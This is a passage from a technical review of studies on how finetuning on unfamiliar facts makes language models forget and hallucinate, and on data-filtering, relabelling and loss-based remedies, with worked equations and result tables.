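Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a key k(x), the vector that represents it in the network, and each answer y has an output direction u(y). If f(x) is the correct answer for x, a matrix W stores all the facts as a sum:

W = Σ u(f(x)) k(x)ᵀ

To recall a fact about x, the network computes a score for every possible answer and gives the highest:

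score(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

Since W is a sum, every stored fact contributes to this score in proportion to the overlap k(x′)ᵀk(x) between its key and the key of x. For keys of length 1, this overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. Facts would stay separate only if all the keys were perpendicular.

Finetuning on a new subject n with answer a changes W as follows:

1. As before, cross-entropy raises the target's score by one minus its probability and lowers each other score by that answer's probability.
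2. A training step of size η therefore adds η [u(a) − ū] k(n)ᵀ to W, where ū is the average of all the output directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities.
3. For an old subject h, multiplying this change by k(h) and then by u(y)ᵀ gives the change in the score of answer y:

change in score(y, h) = η × u(y)ᵀ[u(a) − ū] × k(n)ᵀk(h)

The middle factor depends on the answers, and the last is the overlap between the two keys, so a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to that overlap.

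In a hypothetical example, a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. It initially gives Greece a probability of 1 percent and Italy 30 percent, the output directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and η is 1. One step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.99 times the overlap and lowers Italy's by 0.30 times the overlap. Italy's lead therefore shrinks by 0.90 if the overlap is 0.7, but by only 0.06 if it is 0.05. If Italy initially led by 2, three Greek towns with an overlap of 0.7 would be enough to make the model place Milan in Greece, but it would take more than 30 identifiers with an overlap of 0.05.

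In the experiments, the new places were in many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly canceled. The remainder acts like a random fluctuation with a typical size at most proportional to η√(S/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the keys and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and all the new ones. The model forgets a fact when the fluctuation exceeds the fact's margin, the lead of the right answer over its closest rival. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and their overlap with the known fact, and decrease with the margin. Smaller margins would explain why the model forgot MaybeKnown facts more often than HighlyKnown ones.

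The theory simplifies a great deal, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the keys as fixed, although the drift measurements show they move. Its bounds also assume that no two new facts share an answer, which cannot be true when the facts match a million places to a limited list of countries. Kaplan and colleagues use the theory only to predict which conditions should cause more forgetting.

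Even these predictions conflict with the results if overlap is measured by the cosine in the table above. A million identifiers with a cosine of 0.45 give an S of about 0.45² × 1,000,000, or 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places with a cosine of 0.71 give only about 5,000. The identifiers should then have lowered accuracy more, but they lowered it by at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. This may be because much of the 0.45 comes from a component that all these vectors share. Pushes along a shared direction would largely cancel when the new answers are spread evenly over many countries, so only the part that distinguishes one name from another would matter. Measuring overlap after removing the shared component would give a better test.

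### Surprising words that spread

Training on even one new text can alter a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted strange texts one at a time into the training data of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. One of their 1,320 texts ends by associating joy with the color vermilion. After training on this text in 20 consecutive batches, each with seven ordinary examples, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

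Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. They measured it with prompts on the same theme as the keyword, such as other questions about color:

priming = average of [probability of the keyword after training / probability before training]

Of eight properties of the texts measured before training, the keyword's probability in its own text best predicted priming. Words with a probability below about one in a thousand spread to other answers, while more predictable words hardly did. The pattern appeared in all three model families, and three exposures to a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce it. Priming was much weaker across themes, so learning about the color vermilion had little effect on answers about countries or jobs.

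Each update is nearly as strong for a word with a probability of 1 percent (0.99) as for one with a probability of one in 100,000 (0.99999), so update strength does not explain this threshold. But the rarer word needs a larger total change before the model predicts it confidently. Sun and colleagues tested whether priming simply follows from this extra memorization. Over the first five training steps, priming and memorization rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the mechanism remains unexplained.

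They also tested whether surprise causes the spread. They rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most priming so that related words led up to the keyword. A text that called a ripe banana vermilion, for example, first described the color as a bright red-orange. The rewrites reduced priming by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original texts. In a separate test on PaLM 2, undoing the largest 8 percent of the parameter changes reduced priming by a median of 96 percent with little loss of memorization. A model can therefore memorize a surprising answer without spreading it, much as Kaplan and colleagues' model memorized the identifiers without losing many facts.

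An unknown target is usually improbable, so these results suggest that it could also appear in answers to other questions of the same kind. They don't show how often it would replace a correct answer, since a word's probability can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without changing the model's output. Many of the texts were also false or nonsensical. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, random labels must have been far more surprising than real countries, but replacing the countries with them hardly changed the amount of forgetting.

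### New people in an old memory

*How do language models learn facts?* examines forgetting in a small transformer trained only on biographies of invented people. After the model had learned about 64,000 people, the experimenters finetuned it only on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its knowledge of the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the loss worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

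Gekhman and colleagues saw the reverse order. Their model retained known facts until it had memorized many unknown ones. One likely reason is that most of their training sets also included familiar facts. Another is that the small transformer gave high probability to wrong answers about the new people from the start, so its first updates had to lower those probabilities. Finetuning it on people already in its training data caused no such collapse. Finetuning a model on people who had been rare in its training data raised its accuracy on them from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

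The model's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, which suggests that the damage was elsewhere. To check this, the experimenters trained a network with one hidden layer and no attention to match each of 8,192 random vectors with one of 30 possible answers. When they trained it on new pairs, it forgot the old ones much as the transformer had. They concluded that the main damage was in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately and act much like the matrix W.

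The random vectors had no semantic similarity, but they still overlapped because 64 dimensions cannot hold 8,192 perpendicular vectors. For random vectors of length 1, the squared overlap averages 1/64, so 128 new keys give each old fact an S of about 2, twice a key's squared overlap with itself. Interference and limited capacity are closely related because the more keys a memory stores, the more each key overlaps with the rest in total.

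Some of the lost knowledge can return without further training on it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a transformer learned two separate sets of facts and was then trained on new facts that overlapped with only one of them. Recall of the other set collapsed, recovered as training on the same new facts continued, and later declined slowly. Finetuning had shifted all the old representations together, which hid the facts without erasing them. Normalization, a step in which the network rescales its internal vectors, undid this shift once the model had learned the new facts.

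When the new facts overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. Only where the new answers were differed. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the type of answer hardly mattered, but they measured how far accuracy had fallen from its peak, not whether it had collapsed and recovered.

### Facts that one question reaches and another misses

Dang and colleagues' dataset of invented people, Biography-Reasoning, offers stronger evidence that a model can keep facts it seems to have lost. Besides direct questions, it has 12 tasks that require reasoning from the same facts. In one, the model must give the odd-positioned letters in the first word of a person's major, so the answer for someone who studied dentistry is DNITY. The training answers include the reasoning steps, beginning with the major.

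In one run, the model trained on unfamiliar people for this letter task and on familiar people for everything else. The table compares it with a model trained only on familiar people. All test questions are about familiar people who were not in either model's finetuning data.

| Test question | Familiar people only (percent correct) | Unfamiliar people in the letter task (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
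| What are the odd-positioned letters of the major? | 70.7 | 14.1 |
| What field does the major belong to? | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| What was the major? | 29.7 | 19.0 |
| When did the person die? | 66.5 | 54.5 |

The model has to recall the major before it can name the field, so it still had the facts about majors that it failed to use in the letter task. Scores on the direct question about majors ranged from 16 to 36 percent between runs, so the smaller difference there is less reliable.

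A memory keyed only by people's names cannot explain this result, because the key would be the same in every task. If interference is the cause, the keys must also depend on the question. That would fit Dang and colleagues' earlier finding that the damage spreads mainly between questions with similar wording. It would also make interference harder to distinguish from a learned default that particular wording triggers.

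Their remedy, KnownPatch, saves some familiar examples for the end of finetuning, as in the recovery described earlier. Saving even 5 percent for the end gave substantially better accuracy than shuffling the same examples into the rest. With 20 percent, the model was slightly more accurate on real facts from Wikidata than one trained only on familiar people. Attention to names also increased.

Such a quick recovery is hard to explain if the new facts had displaced the old ones for lack of space. It fits better with a habit that practice can reverse, or with interference that blocks access to a fact without destroying it. In the two studies of invented people, attention changed in Dang and colleagues' models but stayed stable in *How do language models learn facts?*, perhaps because the finetuning formats differed. The small transformer in the latter study continued to read biographies, whereas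 Dang and colleagues switched from biographies to questions and answers, so their models had to learn a new way of retrieving facts while also learning about unfamiliar people.

### Consequences for the noise account

The identifier experiment is strong evidence that unknown targets do not affect known facts uniformly. The identifiers' countries were as unpredictable as those of the name-like places, and the model memorized them equally well, but training on them did far less harm. The third prediction therefore fails in its simple form, since the number of memorized targets matters mainly when their subjects resemble subjects the model already knows.

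A more careful version of the noise account still holds. Noise also harms a classifier unevenly, as the mislabeled cats showed. In Kaplan and colleagues' theory, the new answers also act as noise on stored facts, shifting their scores in unpredictable directions by an amount that depends on overlap. Interference could therefore explain how the harm occurs. But true facts about two towns do not contradict each other. The harm arises because the network stores them together, so a network that kept their keys further apart could learn both.

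Interference between similar subjects does not fully explain why Gekhman and colleagues found harm on relations absent from training. It could explain some of that harm if some test subjects resembled training subjects, even though the questions were different. But Dang and colleagues found losses on real facts after training on invented people, which suggests a weaker but broader effect.

Kaplan and colleagues' results with identifiers do not rule out such an effect. The identifiers lowered accuracy by up to 4 points, and the held-out facts were all HighlyKnown, the kind that a small disturbance is least likely to make a model forget. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on new relations fell by up to 6 points on a test set that also included less firmly known facts. Together, the results suggest strong interference between similar subjects and questions, along with a smaller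 general loss that a habit of guessing could explain.

None of the interference experiments tests the fourth prediction, which concerns fabrication. Kaplan and colleagues' held-out questions all had answers that the base model knew. A model that had memorized a million identifiers might still get Milan right while confidently naming a country for any new identifier. *How do language models learn facts?* comes closer. Its small transformer was less confident about people it had never encountered than about people in its training data, so its confidence still partly reflected what it didn't know. A similar test for the identifiers would give the model new ones and count how often it names a country instead of declining to answer.

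## Trials of changed training data: filtering, relabelling and rewriting

Whatever causes the harm, a developer can try to prevent it by changing the training data. The simplest options are to delete the unknown answers or replace them with "I don't know" or with text the model wrote itself. Stopping training early may also work, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that it is less reliable when a finetuning set mixes many tasks, because each task may have its own best stopping point.

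Each of these changes resembles a remedy that researchers use against wrong labels.

| Remedy for wrong labels | Matching change to finetuning data | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sample selection: drop examples whose labels look wrong | Delete unknown answers, or single unknown claims | The deleted labels are true |
| Label correction: replace a suspicious label with the network's own prediction | Replace the answer with the model's own text | The new text is often less accurate than the old |
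| Abstain class: let the network decline to classify, at a cost | Replace the answer with "I don't know" | The developer decides beforehand where to abstain |

Suppose a classifier receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining. It should abstain whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − c. In the earlier example with four towns, the best guess is right 40 percent of the time, so abstaining is better if its penalty is less than 0.6. Ordinary finetuning has no such penalty, so the developer has to choose which questions get "I don't know" as their target, and a bad choice adds a wrong label to the data.

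The fifth prediction was that deleting or relabelling unknown targets helps, and that a model does best when it trains only on facts it knows reliably. Gekhman and colleagues' short-answer experiments supported the first claim, at least for long training, but contradicted the second.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling Unknown facts, which made up half of the training set, with the answer "I don't know". At early stopping, the resulting model was right on 61.8 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 43.0 percent for a model trained on the original answers. But it answered only 58.7 percent of the test questions, so the two accuracies cover different sets of questions. The table converts the results to percentages of all test questions.

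| Target for Unknown facts | Training length | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At early stopping, relabelling reduced wrong answers by 34.6 points and correct answers by 6.7 points, removing about five wrong answers for each correct one lost. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

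Accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8 percent after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that relabelling reduces overfitting. The share of all questions that the model answered correctly still fell, but by 1.9 points instead of 4.2.

All the main explanations of the harm predict that relabelling will help. The relabelled examples share one target, so they give the model no individual answers to memorize, no reward for guessing, and no new facts to store next to old ones. The trial therefore shows that the remedy works, but not which explanation is right.

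### Relabelling too much

The best-known method of this kind is R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested on three LLaMA-type models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The base model answers each training question once, and the question counts as certain if the answer is right and uncertain otherwise. In the main version, the training data keep every correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. The model is therefore still trained to give the unknown answers, but with a warning attached.

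Zhang and colleagues used a score called average precision to measure whether the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary finetuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. For the largest model, the gain was 0.4 points on ParaRel (a set of simple factual questions) and 17 points on MMLU.

A second version replaces the uncertain answers with expressions of ignorance, as Gekhman and colleagues did. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, a model trained this way replied that his birthplace was not known, while an ordinarily finetuned model said New York instead of the correct answer, Miami. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model as percentages of all questions, calculated from the accuracy and the share of questions answered.

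| Test questions | Ordinary finetuning: correct | Ordinary finetuning: wrong | Relabelled: correct | Relabelled: wrong | Relabelled: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics in the training data | 66.5 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 41.8 | 58.2 | 23.0 | 7.2 | 69.8 |
| MMLU, topics in the training data | 43.0 | 57.0 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| MMLU, new topics | 51.2 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 51.7 |

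On familiar ParaRel topics, relabelling prevented about one wrong answer for each correct answer lost. On the other three sets, it prevented two or three. These trade-offs are much worse than the one Gekhman and colleagues found.

The likely reason is that R-Tuning counts a fact as unknown after one failed attempt, while SliCK requires 170. The base model answered 41.5 percent of the familiar-topic ParaRel questions correctly, and ordinary finetuning raised this to 66.5 percent. So R-Tuning probably relabelled more than half of its training questions, including many that the model could have learned to answer through ordinary finetuning. Some of these would have been MaybeKnown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues found to be the most useful to train on.

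Zhang and colleagues also asked unanswerable questions, such as how long an invented animal called a "Leogoteo" lives in the wild. The relabelled 13-billion-parameter model declined 99.9 percent of the questions about invented things, while the ordinarily finetuned model declined 2.4 percent, even though its prompt allowed it to refuse. This agrees with the fourth prediction and with Kang and colleagues' experiments. The result is weaker evidence that the relabelled model can tell what it knows, because that model also declined more than half of the answerable questions.

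Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call the refusal of questions that a model could have answered "over-refusal". They report that relabelling by correctness reduced accuracy from 45.05 to 28.57 percent on TriviaQA, and from 24.65 to 15.93 percent on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. They propose two causes:

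- **Similar questions get opposite targets.** The model may represent two questions in nearly the same way, yet have got one right and the other wrong. One then keeps its answer and the other becomes "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues counted how many "I don't know" examples had a close neighbor that kept its answer, with a cosine above 0.97, and found substantial numbers across several models and datasets.
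- **The model changes during training.** A question it could not answer at the start may become answerable, but its target remains "I don't know". When Zhu and colleagues finetuned a Llama 3 model on MMLU questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, its probability of a correct answer rose on 69 percent of the questions where it had been below one half.

Both problems are close to ordinary label noise. "I don't know" is a wrong label for a question that the model can answer. Careless relabelling therefore removes true answers that may act as noise, but puts false statements about what the model knows in their place.

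Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, applies sample selection to the new labels. It first finetunes the model, as a trial, on facts the model knows well. If the model improves on a question, CRaFT no longer considers relabelling it "I don't know". Among the rest, CRaFT relabels those on which the model's answers vary most, and it keeps the original answers for questions the model gets right most consistently. Zhu and colleagues report that this reduces over-refusal and improves overall performance.

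*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) measures how many refusals were needless by asking the refused questions again, with an instruction to answer every one, and finding the share the model gets right. It also varies how often the model refuses in the first round just by changing the strength of the instruction and the number of refusals among the examples in the prompt. Because the refusal rate depends partly on the prompt and does not show how many refusals were needless, a fair comparison of two training methods needs to count both needless refusals and wrong answers.

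Learned refusal can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero. It had learned to follow the instruction rather than to recognize questions it could not answer.

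The order in which a model learns different kinds of refusal also matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models from three families to decline harmful requests and, using CRaFT, questions whose answers they did not know. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced correct answers to factual questions, while teaching the knowledge refusals first preserved them.

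### Long answers and ordinary finetuning data

A long answer usually mixes known and unknown claims, so deleting the whole example would discard the known ones too. One answer in LIMA, a widely used set of about a thousand carefully chosen instructions and responses, cites "Klämbt, 2009" for the claim that certain brain cells migrate. The claim may be familiar to a model even if the reference is not.

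Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, removed unfamiliar claims one at a time. They split each response into short factual claims and used the model's own probabilities to estimate how uncertain it was about each. For every token in a claim, they looked at the alternatives the model considered likely and calculated

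certainty(token) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

uncertainty(claim) = 1 − product of the certainties of its tokens.

The calculation ignores alternative tokens that change the subject. Suppose a claim gives the population of Paris as 2 million. If the model gives a combined probability of 0.4 to tokens that mean the same as "2" and 0.2 to tokens that contradict it, the certainty is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the certainty for the rest of the claim is 1, the uncertainty for the whole claim is about 0.33. This measure separates uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the wording, which the training loss alone cannot do.

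Wu and colleagues deleted the most uncertain quarter of the claims and had another language model join the rest into a fluent response. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on LFRQA, a set of long answers to questions in fields such as medicine and finance, with or without LIMA. The models then wrote 500 biographies and described 500 other subjects that Wikipedia does not cover. Truthfulness is the percentage of claims that an automatic fact-checker confirmed. GPT-4o judged informativeness, ignoring accuracy, by comparing each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA alone. A score of 50 means the two were equally informative.

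| Model, trained on all of LFRQA | Test | Truthfulness, original data | Truthfulness, claims cut | Informativeness, original data | Informativeness, claims cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biographies | 50.2 | 70.5 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Other subjects | 73.8 | 88.9 | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Biographies | 49.6 | 54.4 | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Other subjects | 80.6 | 83.1 | 39.9 | 45.2 |

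Cutting uncertain claims improved truthfulness in all 32 comparisons across models, tests and mixtures of data. It reduced informativeness in all 16 comparisons with Llama and in 5 of the 16 with Qwen. The models trained for only three epochs, so unfamiliar claims can apparently do harm well before the late stage of training at which Gekhman and colleagues saw harm. But some of the gain in truthfulness could come from the models learning to write less, since a shorter biography can leave out the details a model is most likely to get wrong.

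In another version, Wu and colleagues left the responses intact and added a list of the claims the model was uncertain about. This is similar to R-Tuning's "I am unsure", but for single claims. On average, the answers were as truthful as after ordinary finetuning. The lists agreed moderately well with the model's measured uncertainty, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on uncertain and on certain claims) of 57 to 72 percent, where guessing would give 50. They were much worse at identifying false claims, at 50 to 55 percent. Even the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty score would rarely have identified false claims with more than 65 percent balanced accuracy, because models are sometimes confident and wrong.

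If unfamiliar claims act as noise, a warning after the answer should leave the harm in place, since the model still has to fit the same targets. The results of both versions are consistent with this. R-Tuning's main version might have the same weakness, but its average precision scores cannot show this because they combine answer quality with the quality of the confidence estimates.

Evidence from models in ordinary use is less direct. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared seven models that developers had finetuned on scientific literature with the general models they started from. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote a 200-word paragraph about a scientific concept without access to documents, then listed references for it.

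Overall, the scientific models did slightly worse than the general ones. The scientific models' median score for claims that a survey article supported was 0.632, compared with 0.667 for the general models. On claims checked by web search, it was 0.600 compared with 0.647. Results for individual pairs varied, and one scientific model, SciTulu-7B, did marginally better than its base model on the first measure.

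References got worse in all seven pairs. The score for citing publications that exist fell from 0.274 for Qwen3-8B to 0.164 for its scientific version, and from 0.059 for Tulu-2-7B to 0.013 for SciTulu-7B. Scientific text is full of author names, dates and titles that a model cannot infer from the sentence before them, so training on it could teach a model to make up references.

The scientific models also used more assertive language, though by only 0.03 on a six-point scale, while giving lower probabilities to the words they wrote. Gao's argument predicts something like this for a model that imitates better-informed writers.

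Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not control how the developers had finetuned the models or on what data, and did not measure which facts were unknown. Forgetting, errors in the papers or a change of style could explain the decline equally well. The automatic checks of claims also agreed poorly with human judgments. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for claims checked by web search and 0.05 for claims checked against survey articles. The citation check was much more reliable, matching manual checks 90 percent of the time.

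### Training on the model's own writing

Ren and colleagues found that models often did better after training on their own wrong answers than after training on the correct ones. Training a model on its own answers is the counterpart of label correction, and two studies tried it with long answers.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used FActScore, which splits a text into claims and checks each one, to score biographies written by Llama-2-7B. The untuned model scored 39.1 with a few examples in the prompt, and 55.4 when it was also given retrieved documents. They then finetuned the model on biographies from each source, covering 500 people, and tested it on 183 other people without documents.

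| Biographies used for finetuning | FActScore of the source | FActScore after finetuning | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, from memory | 39.1 | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| The model's own, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

Training on the more accurate text produced a less accurate model. Both models stated about the same number of correct facts per biography, but the one trained on retrieved facts stated about two more false ones. The difference was small, at 2.2 points on biographies of 183 people, so the experiment is weak evidence on its own. The difference was much larger when Lin and colleagues used the same texts for preference training.

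They turned the finding into a procedure for general instructions. The model first classifies each instruction as factual, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, or creative, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. Creative instructions keep their human-written responses. For each factual instruction, the untuned model is shown five similar examples from the dataset and writes ten responses, which replace the human one. The new responses can copy the style of the human ones without having to contain the same facts.

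Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, separated two choices that FLAME's pilot study combined, namely who writes the text and how to filter it. They used three 7-billion-parameter models and three kinds of text: biographies, summaries of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. The procedure had four steps:

1. Take either a Wikipedia text about each subject or ten texts that the model itself wrote about it.
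2. Split every text into short claims.
3. Remove claims with one of two filters. The document filter removes claims that the Wikipedia article does not support. The internal filter is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states as it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true.
4. Have another model join the remaining claims into a new text. If no claims remain, the target becomes a refusal.

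Newman and colleagues trained the probe on labeled claims about a separate group of subjects. They also kept the number of claims about each subject the same in every version of the data, to keep length from affecting the results. The table gives the results for biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Training text | Filter | Correct claims (percent) | Claims per answer | Requests declined (percent) |
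|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further finetuning | None | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| Model's own | Documents | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

The random filter kept the required number of claims whether or not they were true. Many must have been false, since the model got only 29.6 percent of its claims right on the test subjects. Training on this text still worked almost as well as training on Wikipedia. The randomly filtered text did better than Wikipedia in six of the nine combinations of model and subject matter. This would be hard to explain if the harm a target does depended on whether it is true.

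The probe also beat the document filter on the model's own text in every combination, by 0.1 to 8 points, although the document filter left fewer false claims in the data. On Wikipedia text, where every claim was presumably true, the probe raised accuracy by 6 to 30 points in eight combinations and rejected every claim in the ninth. These results are the clearest support for treating unfamiliar true statements as noise, because removing them improved accuracy. The gains were generally largest for subjects that rarely appear in a large public collection of training text, since claims about those subjects should be unfamiliar most often.

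The comparison favors the model's own writing in one respect, because Newman and colleagues trained on the Wikipedia texts for ten times as many steps to make up for having one text per subject instead of ten. If harm grows as a model memorizes unfamiliar facts, the extra repetition would have increased it. The comparison between filters on the model's own text does not have this problem.

The probe may also work partly by selecting vaguer claims, which give a model trained on them fewer chances to be wrong. In a sample of about 100 claims on which the two filters disagreed, those that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed.

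Accuracy improved, but the biographies lost much of their detail. The untuned model's biographies each contained roughly 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones. After training on its own probe-filtered text, the model wrote biographies with about 8 correct claims and 2 or 3 wrong ones, and it wrote none for 29 percent of the people. Averaged over all requests, the number of correct claims fell by about two-thirds. Training on Wikipedia produced equally short answers and nearly as many refusals, so the probe did not cause most of this loss. Newman and colleagues had limited the length of all the training texts and had put a refusal wherever no claims were left.

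Some of the benefit carried over to other kinds of text. After training on its own probe-filtered summaries of books and films, Mistral got 68.6 percent of its claims in biographies right, but it declined 44.5 percent of the requests. Training on biographies raised its accuracy on summaries from 13.6 to 59.7 percent, and it declined only 2.5 percent of the requests. The model had evidently learned something about when to make a claim, not just facts about one subject.

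### Teaching the facts first

Filtering and relabelling both accept that some facts are unknown and remove them from the targets. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, instead make the facts known before finetuning begins. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two LoRA adapters, the small sets of added weights described earlier. If θ₀ stands for the original parameters, the steps are:

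1. **Learn the facts.** Train a knowledge adapter, Δ_know, on simple statements of every fact that the finetuning answers require, each in several wordings. For example, it learns that John Estes was born in 1987.
2. **Learn the task.** Freeze the knowledge adapter and train a skill adapter, Δ_skill, on the actual task, such as writing a biography of John Estes. The model now has the parameters θ₀ + Δ_know + Δ_skill.
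3. **Remove the facts.** Discard the knowledge adapter and use the model with θ₀ + Δ_skill.

The first step adds John Estes's birth year to K, the information that the model can use, so the answers are no longer unknown during the second step. The skill adapter can then lower its loss by learning to look up facts, without memorizing them or guessing.

The method also works with invented people. Liu and colleagues create several versions of a fictional person, such as Avery Linwood, and train a separate knowledge adapter on each. One version might contain only her birth year and another only her birthplace. They then train a single skill adapter with each knowledge adapter in turn. The prompt always asks for a biography of Avery Linwood, but the right answer depends on the facts in the current knowledge adapter. A memorized answer would usually be wrong, so the skill adapter has to rely on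 the stored facts.

To teach abstention, they vary how many wordings of a fact the knowledge adapter sees. They treat facts with few or no wordings as unfamiliar and set the task answer for them to "I don't know". This avoids much of the difficulty with R-Tuning's labels, because the developer knows which fictional facts the model has had a chance to learn and does not have to estimate this from a few sampled answers.

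During training, the model never sees a real task without the knowledge adapter, so it might have failed to use its original knowledge in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that it succeeded, and that Prereq-Tune was more accurate than earlier methods on short questions, biographies and medical explanations. This is good evidence that training on the same answer can help or harm a model, depending on whether it knows the fact at the time. Dang and colleagues' KnownPatch also relies on the order of training, but it repairs the damage afterwards by saving familiar examples for the end.

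### When the new facts are wanted

Deleting unknown facts makes most sense when finetuning is meant to teach a model how to respond and the model has already learned the facts it needs in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta applied this principle to its Llama 3 models, choosing instruction-tuning examples that agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining.

The principle is less useful to a hospital or company that finetunes a model to teach it facts it lacks. A filter based on the model's knowledge would remove the examples that the developer wants it to learn. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that if a model knows nothing about a field, their method could reduce its hallucinations there only by teaching it to decline every question. They also warn that a model may know less about people of some genders or races, and might learn to decline requests about them more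 often.

Feldman's argument for memorizing rare true answers also applies to filtering, but none of the filtering trials described here measured the benefit of memorizing them. Their test questions were about new subjects, so the model could not have answered any of them by recalling a deleted fact.

Developers also have to repeat the work of filtering for every model. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to label their dataset, and the labels apply only to PaLM 2-S. A test that generates fewer answers per question, such as R-Tuning's single attempt, misclassifies more questions and so discards more answers that the model could have used.

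A developer who wants the model to use the new facts could supply them in the prompt, where the model does not have to recall them. With Prereq-Tune, Liu and colleagues propose another option, which is to keep separate knowledge adapters and attach whichever one a task requires, while the same skill adapter handles the form of the answer. The facts would then stay available without being targets the model has to guess at during finetuning. But the knowledge adapter would still have to store them, and Pletenev and colleagues found that even a very small adapter trained on new facts can make a model lose facts it knew before.

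## Trials of changed losses and restricted updates

A developer can also change how the model learns instead of changing the training data. Researchers who study label noise use losses that limit the influence of improbable targets, and the sixth prediction was that such losses would help with unknown facts. Researchers who study continual learning, which means training a network on new material without losing what it learned before, limit how much training can change the model.

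### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the target. A widely used family of losses is

loss = (1 − pᵃ) / a

where a is a number above 0 that the developer chooses. When a is close to 0, pᵃ is close to 1 + a log p, so the loss approaches −log p, which is cross-entropy. When a is 1, the loss is 1 − p. Apart from a constant factor, this is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's probabilities and a perfect prediction. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, credit the family to Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) and the proof that mean absolute error tolerates uniform noise to Ghosh and colleagues (2017).

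The proof relies on a simple property. With c classes, adding up the loss 1 − p over every class that could have been the label always gives c − 1, whatever the model predicts. Suppose uniform noise has a rate of τ, and let L be the loss on the true label. The losses on the other labels then add up to c − 1 − L, and the average loss under noise is

(1 − τ) L + (τ / (c − 1)) (c − 1 − L) = τ + (1 − τc / (c − 1)) L.

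With ten classes and 40 percent noise, the loss on the noisy labels is about 0.4 + 0.56 L, where L is the loss on the clean labels. Because the noise only shrinks the loss and adds a constant, the model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the clean ones. This holds as long as the true label is more common than any single wrong one.

Cross-entropy lacks this property because its sum over the classes grows without limit as the model becomes confident. In the image experiments that Lemire Paquin and colleagues review, mean absolute error was much more robust than cross-entropy, but it trained slowly and often did worse on clean test data. Values of a between 0 and 1 are a compromise between the two losses.

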